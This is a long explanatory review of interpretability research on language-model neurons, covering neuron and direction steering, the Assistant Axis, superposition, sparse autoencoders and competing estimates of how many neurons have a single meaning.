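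The 4% figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency of the neurons that matter most. Keeping 10% of a model's neurons leaves at least 22,000 per example, and many of these must have scores so small that their ranking changes easily. By comparison, Arora and colleagues needed only a couple of hundred neurons for verb agreement.

The choice of attribution method is a more serious problem. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a form of integrated gradients on the same tasks. On average, only 16% of the neurons that either method selected for a task were selected by both. Anyone who claims that certain neurons form the circuit for a behaviour should therefore name the method used and, ideally, test the neurons by ablation.

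### Traits as directions

For a trait like flattery, researchers often work with a direction in the residual stream instead of individual neurons. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) finds such a direction, or vector, with the contrast method. The process can start from just a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Adding the vector to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait during a conversation by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the vector. Later researchers combined such vectors to control several traits at once.

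In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a chatbot's whole manner. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the residual stream over the replies that fitted each role. The main difference among these averages was similar in all three models, with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The axis is the average for the model's normal replies minus the average for all the roles.

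Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. Under a push, it said it was "Alex Carter", a developer with over a decade of experience. Under a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. Under the strongest pushes, Llama and Gemma both produced mystical, theatrical prose.

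This result suggests that some "theatrical" neurons could make a chatbot theatrical by moving it away from its usual Assistant manner, without representing theatre. Researchers could test this by measuring how far a push on such a neuron moves the model along the axis.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. They set a minimum value along it and corrected the residual stream only when it fell below that value. With a minimum of 10, for example, a value of 7 rises to 10 and a value of 12 stays the same. They applied this in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. On prompts that assign the model a character likely to help with harmful requests, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and minimum value that best balanced these measures,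 so on other prompts the benefit might be smaller or performance might drop.

A single direction can be made up of many parts. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish the Assistant, assigned characters and characters in stories in Gemma 3 4B. After filtering, between 108 and 225 features remained in each of three layers. Some changed the tone, some brought in a subject such as dogs or teaching, and a few brought back the Assistant. Assigned characters kept many of the Assistant's features, while story characters mostly lacked them. The researchers also found features that switch the model into an immersive mode. This mode could appear when a user expressed strong emotion, and it made the ordinary Assistant theatrical.

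### Searching for a set

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, steer with a set of units instead of one neuron or a full direction. They call these units neurons, but each is a single entry in the output of an attention head, not an MLP neuron.

The method chooses the set by comparing each unit's average activation on prompts with ten worked examples of a task to its average on prompts with none. It multiplies this difference by a gradient to estimate how much the unit would help the model do the task without examples. It starts with the best units by this estimate, then repeatedly adjusts which units are in the set and how strongly it changes each one's activation.

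The repetition matters because pushes interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x into two units and multiplies them, so that the output is x². Suppose x is 2 and the output is 4. Adding 1 to the input raises the output to 9, a gain of 5. Adding 1 to one of the copies raises it to 6, a gain of 2. Doing both gives 4 × 3 = 12, a gain of 8 rather than 5 + 2 = 7. A method that scores each unit alone misses the extra 1, and in a large network the errors can be much bigger.

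They tested sets of 64 units on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words. The comparison is a function vector, a dense direction built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on prompts without examples:

| Steering method | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3-8B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3-8B, answer in prompt |
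|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| Function vector, best layer | 57 | 63 | 33 | 43 |
| 64 units, first estimate | 66 | 73 | 53 | 65 |
| 64 units after refinement | 89 | 98 | 87 | 98 |

The 64 units are fewer than 0.1% of those available, and for many tasks 4 to 32 were enough. Small sets worked better when they could spread over several layers. But the sets have an advantage in the comparison with function vectors, because the search adjusts them to produce the right answers, while a function vector is only an average.

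Steering a whole reply toward a given style or theme took more units. On AxBench, which tests steering on hundreds of concepts, sets of about 2,300 units in Gemma-2 2B and 3,600 in the 9B model matched recent dense methods. Sets cut to 1,024 units performed as well, and 64 units still did about as well as some dense baselines.

In the 9B model, Ernst and colleagues examined sets of 256 units for 150 concepts that the model expressed well. Related concepts tended to share units, but 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, across concepts that had little in common. These units probably help the model express almost any concept, so a unit in the set for a style isn't necessarily specific to that style.

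### One neuron, a set or a direction

None of these studies used all three methods (steering with a single neuron, a set of neurons and a direction) on the same model and trait, so their results allow only a rough comparison.

A single neuron can have a strong effect. L23N8079 switched most of 50 answers, and Shone and Dunlap found that well-chosen write directions steered about as well as trained methods. A set of neurons works better when the behaviour needs several parts of the model to change together. In Ernst and colleagues' tests, one unit was sometimes enough, but sets of 64 were far more reliable and worked better on average than a dense direction.

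Side effects depend on how a researcher intervenes as well as on the number of units. The constant push on L9N7515 made replies less coherent and less useful. Correcting Llama and Qwen along the Assistant Axis did not lower their scores on four tests, but that method acts only when the model leaves its normal range. A strong enough constant push along the same axis damaged the text. AxBench's score includes fluency and how well replies follow the user's instructions, so the larger sets matched the dense methods even with these side effects counted.

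A single neuron is the easiest to inspect because it has one set of weights and one list of texts that activate it, but automatic descriptions such as NeuronScope's predict its activations only roughly. Sets of neurons quickly become harder to inspect as they grow. Shilov and colleagues could test every combination of six neurons in 64 runs per prompt, but testing the 23 neurons in the Texas diagram the same way would take more than 8 million. A direction has thousands of entries that mean little separately, so researchers label it by what lies close to it. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant Axis with directions for 240 traits and found "transparent" and "grounded" towards one end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" towards the other. These labels describe the model's manner without identifying the neurons that produce it.

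## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

If a neuron has one clear trigger, a researcher can hope to say what it does. Neuron 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1 became the standard example of a neuron without one. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described it as firing for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If many neurons are like this, a high activation doesn't show what is in the picture, and changing a neuron's activation may affect several unrelated things.

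For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the network has more features than neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata proposed that a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape found in both. Researchers can still study neurons like this one at a time if each has a theme that nobody has noticed, but if the mixture is arbitrary, they first have to separate the features.

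### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how ordinary training can produce such sharing. They used a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

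W contains one direction for each feature, and b sets a threshold for each feature. The network uses the same directions to store the features and to read them out. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ match x, and errors on important features count for more.

When a network has two dimensions for representing five features, the number it keeps depends on how rare the features are. If all five are usually present, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle.

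Call the features A to E in order around the circle. To read a feature out, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction. If only A is present, with a value of 1, the reading for every feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and A's. The table also shows what happens when two features are present:

| Present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Reading of D | Reading of E | Left after subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU |
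|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A: 0.69 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B: 0.31 |

In the first row, B and E have readings of 0.31 although neither is present. This is interference, and a threshold of 0.31 removes it. The threshold also lowers A's own reading to 0.69, but the network can correct this by making every direction about 1.2 times as long and raising the threshold to 0.45. A's reading is then 1 and the others are 0.

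The network makes errors when two features occur together. With A and B present, both come out too strong compared with the first row. With A and C present, their directions add up to a vector that points along B, so the network outputs B and misses both A and C.

The interference from representing five features in two dimensions is acceptable when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each feature independently occurs in half of all inputs, about five in six of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. That share falls to one in five if each feature occurs in 10% of inputs, and to one in fifty at 1%. A network that gave two features their own dimensions would avoid this interference, but it would never represent the other three.

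If the two dimensions are neurons, the first has an activation of 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D, so it responds to all five features. These features share the neuron only because there are more features than neurons, so a researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find no common theme. Cat faces and car fronts would be good candidates for sharing a neuron, since they rarely appear in the same part of a photograph.

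In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, a twentieth of the interference between neighbours in the example. Such a space can therefore hold far more than 4,096 features, as long as few of them are present at once.

### Polysemantic without superposition

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, but researchers often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably. A post on the Alignment Forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three other causes.

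One reason is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons store two features, one along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. There is no superposition, because there are no more features than neurons.

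The second reason is that a feature may not be a straight direction. A network might place the seven days of the week around a circle, using two neurons as the axes. Each neuron would then respond to several days, and it would be more natural to describe the circle than either neuron.

In the third case, the network uses combinations of neurons as a code. Three neurons that are each either on or off can label eight items, just as three binary digits can represent the numbers 0 to 7. Each neuron is on for four of the items, which may have nothing in common, and only the whole pattern identifies an item.

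The remedy depends on the cause. When the features are at right angles to each other, a rotation is enough to separate them, and the new list of features is no longer than the list of neurons. Separating features in superposition requires a longer list.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard way to get a longer list is to train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature activations, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions it has learned:

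z = ReLU(E x + c)

x̂ = D z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The columns of D are the learned directions. The first part of the loss is small when the copy x̂ is accurate. The second part is an L1 penalty, which keeps most of z at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The five-feature example shows why this could recover the original features. When only B is present, x is (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild x from one feature with an activation of 1. One that has learned only the two axes needs activations of 0.31 and 0.95, which add up to 1.26, so its penalty is larger. The penalty also makes the rebuilt x slightly too small, because with λ at 0.1 the loss is lowest when B's activation is 0.95 instead of 1.

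Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which Astral Codex Ten discussed in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, made the method popular. The researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. They also rated how interpretable the neurons were. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

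Autoencoders worked less well on larger models. Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that the best autoencoders of the time lost a lot of information. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in published results because they reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since reducing loss takes more computing power the lower it already is.

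Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) sums up the disappointment that followed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked just as well.

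Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, points out that sparse autoencoders fail to eliminate polysemanticity even when they copy a network's activity accurately, and suggests that networks store how features combine as well as which features are present. The company Goodfire notes that the method looks only for straight lines, although many concepts seem to lie on curved shapes, like the circle of weekdays. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These autoencoders often get similar summary scores to ones trained on real models, so a good score doesn't show that the model learned the features.

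Most of these problems are with autoencoders and don't refute the theory of superposition. A network could store its features in superposition even if a particular method failed to separate them. But the argument for giving up on neurons depended partly on having a better alternative, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

### The V shape and its offshoots

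Cammarata's new account of neuron 4e:55 began with a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, he spent a few seconds asking what single thing the images might show and saw that they all contained a V. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* lists two more triggers, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common. He also counts more than a hundred neurons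 in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When he is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without using groups of nouns.

Cammarata's main explanation for language models is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the first and last triggers unrelated, but each step between them makes sense. Cammarata says the idea appeared in a forgotten subsection of the 2021 work on CLIP's multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

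He blames some of the remaining mixtures on poor tools. His tool listed several unrelated functions for a neuron about the *Titanic*. On many of these texts, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only earlier words. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

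Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence that first suggested superposition. Olah and colleagues had found a car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and took it to be stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

His most direct experiment was to retrain InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added ordinary later improvements to the architecture, designed to help deep layers learn. Nearly every neuron in the last layer then became easy to interpret. He concludes that the old layers were messy because they had learned badly. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but it doesn't show that language models, which have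 far more to represent, are also free of superposition.

### Can a broad label unify any list?

Any two things have something in common, so a determined researcher can nearly always find a phrase that covers both. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's idea of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and said several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

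The cat and car neuron shows how easy it is to find a theme. Cat faces and car fronts also share two bright spots, the eyes or headlights, on either side of a central ridge. The label "a face with two eyes" would cover foxes and perhaps bullet trains too, but unlike the V, it doesn't cover flames and pool tables. If the label were right, the neuron should also fire for a dobermann, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

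These tests are useful because they could have gone against the label. But a dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so if the neuron had fired for one, that could easily have been counted as another V. The cat legs on the 2020 list raise the same problem, since they don't obviously form a V, but someone who wanted to see one probably could. If the author decides whether a label fits after seeing the neuron's response, the label can't fail.

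A researcher can test a label by writing it down first and having someone else, who can't see the activations, sort new images by whether the label fits. The researcher then measures the label's precision and recall. This penalizes broad labels. Suppose the neuron fires strongly on 1% of images and "pointed things" covers 20% of all images. Even if the label includes every image that makes the neuron fire strongly, its precision can't exceed 5%. "Cat faces or car fronts" might cover only 2% of images, so its precision could reach 50%, and it would then predict the neuron's firing better despite being a clumsier label.

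Drawings would provide an even stricter test. The study of curve detectors used drawings in which only the curve changed, and a researcher could do the same with a V, varying its angle and rounding its corner on an empty background. A detector for V shapes should respond to the bare drawing, while a neuron that combines a cat detector with a car detector should hardly respond. For the combined neuron, the researcher would also find two separate sources of activation in the weights from the previous layer.

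Labels can also be too elaborate. One label that thezvi quotes from the essay describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out better than an expensive one. A long enough label can fit any twenty texts, and only testing it on new texts can show whether it fits more than those twenty.

An appendix to the work by Tigges and colleagues describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The link could be geography, since Colorado has a lot of tornadoes, or spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado". Either explanation is easy to believe once we know the pair. If the link is geography, the neuron should also respond to Kansas, and if it is spelling, it should respond to "bravado". A few test sentences would show whether either is right.

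Researchers could also test the person or model writing the labels. They could make false lists by mixing one trigger from each of several unrelated neurons, then ask the labeller for a common theme. If the labeller finds one for most false lists, then finding one for a real neuron is weak evidence that its triggers are related. This control is worth running because the annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns as readily for random directions in BERT as for its neurons.

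Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what we choose to call one concept, so they group its firings by computational role instead of theme. The answer then depends less on how cleverly someone words the concept, but someone still has to decide how different two groups must be to count as separate roles.

### Where the two explanations differ

Superposition and recursive generalization both predict neurons with long, odd lists of triggers, so finding more such lists won't settle the matter. They differ in other ways:

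| What to look at | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that share a neuron | They seldom occur together and need nothing else in common | Each resembles another trigger of the same neuron |
| The same network trained again from a new random start | Mostly different things share a neuron | Similar things share a neuron |
| A smaller network | More unrelated things per neuron | Broader concepts per neuron |
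| The neuron during training | A new trigger can be of any kind | A new trigger branches off from an old one |
| Later neurons | They read combinations of neurons to tell the triggers apart | They use what the triggers have in common |

Cammarata has evidence on three of these rows. He trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He saw no sign that the small versions mixed unrelated things. When he retrained the original design and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they came to respond to related things. He also found no later neurons that recover the car from the dog neurons. This last finding is the weakest evidence, because it concerns one circuit and few researchers have looked for others.

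On the second row, the evidence leans the other way. When Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random weights, only a little over 1% of the neurons in one copy had close matches in the others. We would expect this if each copy packed features together differently. It could also happen if every copy groups related things but draws the boundaries in different places, so that one copy has a neuron for boats and another has one for sea travel. To tell these apart, someone would have to check whether pairs of triggers that share a neuron in one copy also share one in the others.

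One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to texts about a password cracker and about the Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the same next word fits both. In general, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A researcher who judges only by triggers would count many such neurons as evidence of superposition, even though their outputs have a simple explanation.

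### The case for superposition

The strongest argument for superposition applies to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. The model has 458,752 neurons, or 112 per dimension, and each adds its own write direction to the stream. Even if each neuron had exactly one job, their outputs would have to overlap, and later layers would have to handle the interference.

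Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts this but argues that the sharing doesn't extend to MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and superposition in both would cause too much noise. Suppose 100 features of strength 1 are active at one position, along random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers. Reading any other feature's direction then picks up a typical error of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, which a threshold can mostly remove. With 1,000 active features, the error is about 0.49, half the size of a real signal. Superposition in the neurons would add more interference at every layer.

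Linsefors considers whether networks could correct these errors, and thinks the correction would probably use more resources than it saves. The last argument is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into separate components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were packing in extra computations, we would expect more components than neurons. However, the count would also be low if VPD missed rare components.

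There is also evidence that some features have no neuron of their own, such as the extra curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* adds that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. Cammarata could reply that using several neurons to represent an in-between curve is ordinary composition. That is harder to claim if one neuron helps represent several unrelated features, so the key question is what else those seemingly uninterpretable neurons do.

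A network might also store features in weak activations. A feature spread over fifty neurons would add only a little to each neuron's activation and would never appear among the strongest examples of any of them. Every neuron could then seem to respond to only one thing, while the network stored many other features in the weak activations. Examining only strong activations can't rule this out. Tigges and colleagues tested the idea by removing the weakest activations, which had only a modest effect on the model, so these features can't contribute much to its ordinary performance. They could still matter for rare tasks that barely affect the average.

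According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda has a similar worry about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is a joke, but it shows how a combination code works, with each neuron having a sensible label while the meaning depends on which neurons fire together. Accurate labels for every neuron would still leave the pairs to be checked, and a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs.

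## How many neurons have a single job

Published estimates of the share of neurons with one clear meaning range from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in October 2026. The models changed in that time, but so did the counting method, which alone can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

### Labels that have to predict

The low figure comes from OpenAI. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The procedure had three steps:

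1. GPT-4 read excerpts that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation next to each token, and wrote a short description of what they shared.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which became the label's score.

A correlation of 0.71 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's labels accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who started the project, now says that figure came from the project's most generous measure.

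The score measures how well a label predicts a neuron's activation on each token, so a neuron with one simple job can score low if its label is slightly wrong. Suppose a neuron fires just before the word "ship" and helps the model predict it. On "The old ship sailed at dawn", its activation is 8 at "old" and 0 everywhere else. Given the label "ships", the predicting model would give a high value at "ship" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation over the six words would be −0.2. The label "the word before 'ship'" would score 1.

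A neuron with two unrelated triggers can also be mistaken for one with a single job. For example, a neuron that fires on "ship" and "tax" could get a perfect score with the label "the words 'ship' and 'tax'". The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons for which GPT-4 found a label that scored well. The other 98.3% include neurons with several jobs and neurons with one job that GPT-4 described badly or couldn't simulate.

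Asking for one short label made failure more likely, because a neuron may respond to several different things. Liu and colleagues add that existing labelling methods either write the description in a single attempt or pick the best of a few, without using the errors to improve it.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic had tried to change the neurons themselves. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a new activation function, SoLU, which makes the neurons of a layer compete. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of a softmax, the same calculation that turns token scores into probabilities:

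SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …)

In a layer of three neurons with values 4, 1 and 1, SoLU gives about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. If the values are 2, 2 and 2, each falls to 0.67. A feature that sits in one neuron therefore passes through nearly intact, while one spread evenly over several loses most of its strength, so training should favour one neuron per feature.

The share of neurons that seemed interpretable at first glance rose from 35% with an ordinary activation function to 60% with SoLU, but the SoLU models were worse at predicting text. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function fixed this, though the researchers suspected that it did so partly by letting superposition back in. LayerNorm rescales a layer's activations, so it can enlarge a pattern made of many weak ones. Someone who looked only at the strong activations would see neurons that seemed interpretable and miss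 any information in the weak ones.

The starting figure of 35% is for ordinary neurons and came a year before OpenAI's 1.7%. The two figures probably differ mainly because seeing a pattern in a neuron's examples is much easier than writing a phrase that predicts its activations. The models also differed.

### The audits of October 2026

In October 2026 Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. The Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points either way.

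Cammarata's main figures come from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In audits he calls preliminary, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token, and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

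| Year | Model | Unit | Judge | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic's test models, ordinary activation function | Neuron | Raters | A meaning apparent at first glance | 35% |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | GPT-4 | A label that predicts over half the variation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Cammarata, with AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | Goodfire's preliminary audits | One main job | About 90% |

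GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects better tools and an easier standard. The published figures don't separate these two effects. Someone could separate them by running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL and scoring the new labels by the 2023 method, or by using the 2026 judge to grade the 2023 labels. The newsletter thezvi, though otherwise positive, makes the same complaint about the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

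The unit being counted also changed, from neurons to poles. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so its neurons in effect have only a positive pole, while Qwen3's gated neurons have two poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, then 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs may be different, since the poles respond to different directions in the residual stream. So most neurons could have two jobs even if 90% of poles have one main job.

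Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. The 2% to 4% that nobody yet understands would still be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

### Where the threshold goes

A judge has to decide how weak an activation may be before it stops counting. Cammarata says in a long note that this choice has a big effect. He gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose weak activations bring in sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. Suppose such a neuron fires 1,000 times in a sample of text (the counts are invented):

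| Firings counted | Number | About the *Titanic* | About any ship or voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 8 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Activation above 4 | 200 | 85% | 100% |
| Activation above 1 | 1,000 | 47% | 75% |

Suppose also that a neuron passes if 80% of its firings fit one description. With the description "the *Titanic*", the neuron passes at the two higher thresholds and fails at the lowest. It also fails at the lowest with "any ship or voyage", but if most of the remaining firings concern steam engines, it would pass with "travel in the age of steam". A broader description can always offset a lower threshold, so an audit that fixes neither can reach almost any percentage of neurons with a single job.

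Cammarata also distinguishes between two ways of setting the threshold: a fixed percentile, such as the strongest 0.1% of tokens, or a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. The two agree for some neurons and differ badly for others. If a neuron fires on only 1 token in 100,000, the strongest 0.1% contains 100 tokens, and 99 of them are background noise. The neuron would look meaningless although it has a very precise trigger. Cammarata is somewhat against standardising the choice and would rather follow each neuron's own range and sparsity. That suits the study of one neuron, but it gives the judge more freedom when the aim is to measure what percentage of neurons have a single job.

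Weak activations may also have meanings of their own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) ties concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of the whole neuron. Changing the activation only within a concept's range still manipulated that concept effectively, and did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the neuron completely. An audit of only the strongest range of such a neuron would find one of its jobs and miss the others.

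### Nanda's objections

The IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, which applies directly to the percentages. He also worries about completeness, and that concern would remain even with a strict definition.

Cammarata concedes much of the first objection. He writes in the essay that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer and what one counts as one thing, for example whether related idioms in two languages belong together. He included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. In sets he examined more closely, he estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

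That last figure includes neurons with two or three related meanings, since these are "not an arbitrary mixture", so it doesn't show how many neurons have a single job. Cammarata thinks how the meanings are related matters more than how many there are, because the relation shows why they share a neuron. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and prefers to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". He compares neurons to control flow, the part of a computer program that determines which steps run next.

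This is a reasonable position, but it gives up the claim that the percentages were supposed to support. If related meanings are acceptable, the count depends on whether a judge can tell related meanings from unrelated ones, and Nanda and Cammarata disagree about that for the same neurons. Until someone resolves the disagreement with a test that doesn't rely on either man's judgment, 90% is an estimate of how often one group of researchers found a neuron's meanings coherent.

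According to the passages in thezvi, Cammarata expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they could be doing. Mapping a whole network may therefore be easier than mapping only the parts we care about. This is an argument rather than a measurement, though the retrained InceptionV1 gives it some support, since he says he mostly understands that network. Language models have far more neurons and far more to represent, and nobody has yet fully mapped one.

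### Counting roles instead of themes

In Goodfire's technical companion, Tigges and colleagues count computational roles instead of themes. They group firings that have similar causes earlier in the network and similar uses later in it. They call each group a mode, and modes can be weighed by how much they affect the output.

They applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed the others. This is a weaker claim than 90%, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

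Tigges and colleagues then tested their descriptions in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that could be undone.
- Texts written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

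The second test improves on a correlation because it weights each error by how much it raises the model's loss. A wrong prediction on a token where the neuron hardly matters therefore barely lowers the label's score. If 0.10 of the loss added by ablating a neuron is recoverable, the simulated activations recover 0.073.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is usually about something else entirely, so even a vague description would separate it from passages that activate the neuron. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage and the neuron fires on 1% of all passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flagged passage in six would activate the neuron. The test also can't show whether a neuron has only one job, because a description that lists two unrelated triggers would pass just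 as well.

All this concerns only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues defend that restriction with an ablation. In each layer, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that these sparsity figures come from one model, in which the ablation also left an always-active group of neurons untouched. The post reports the same kind of measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asks what share of the neurons each model has to keep on each token.

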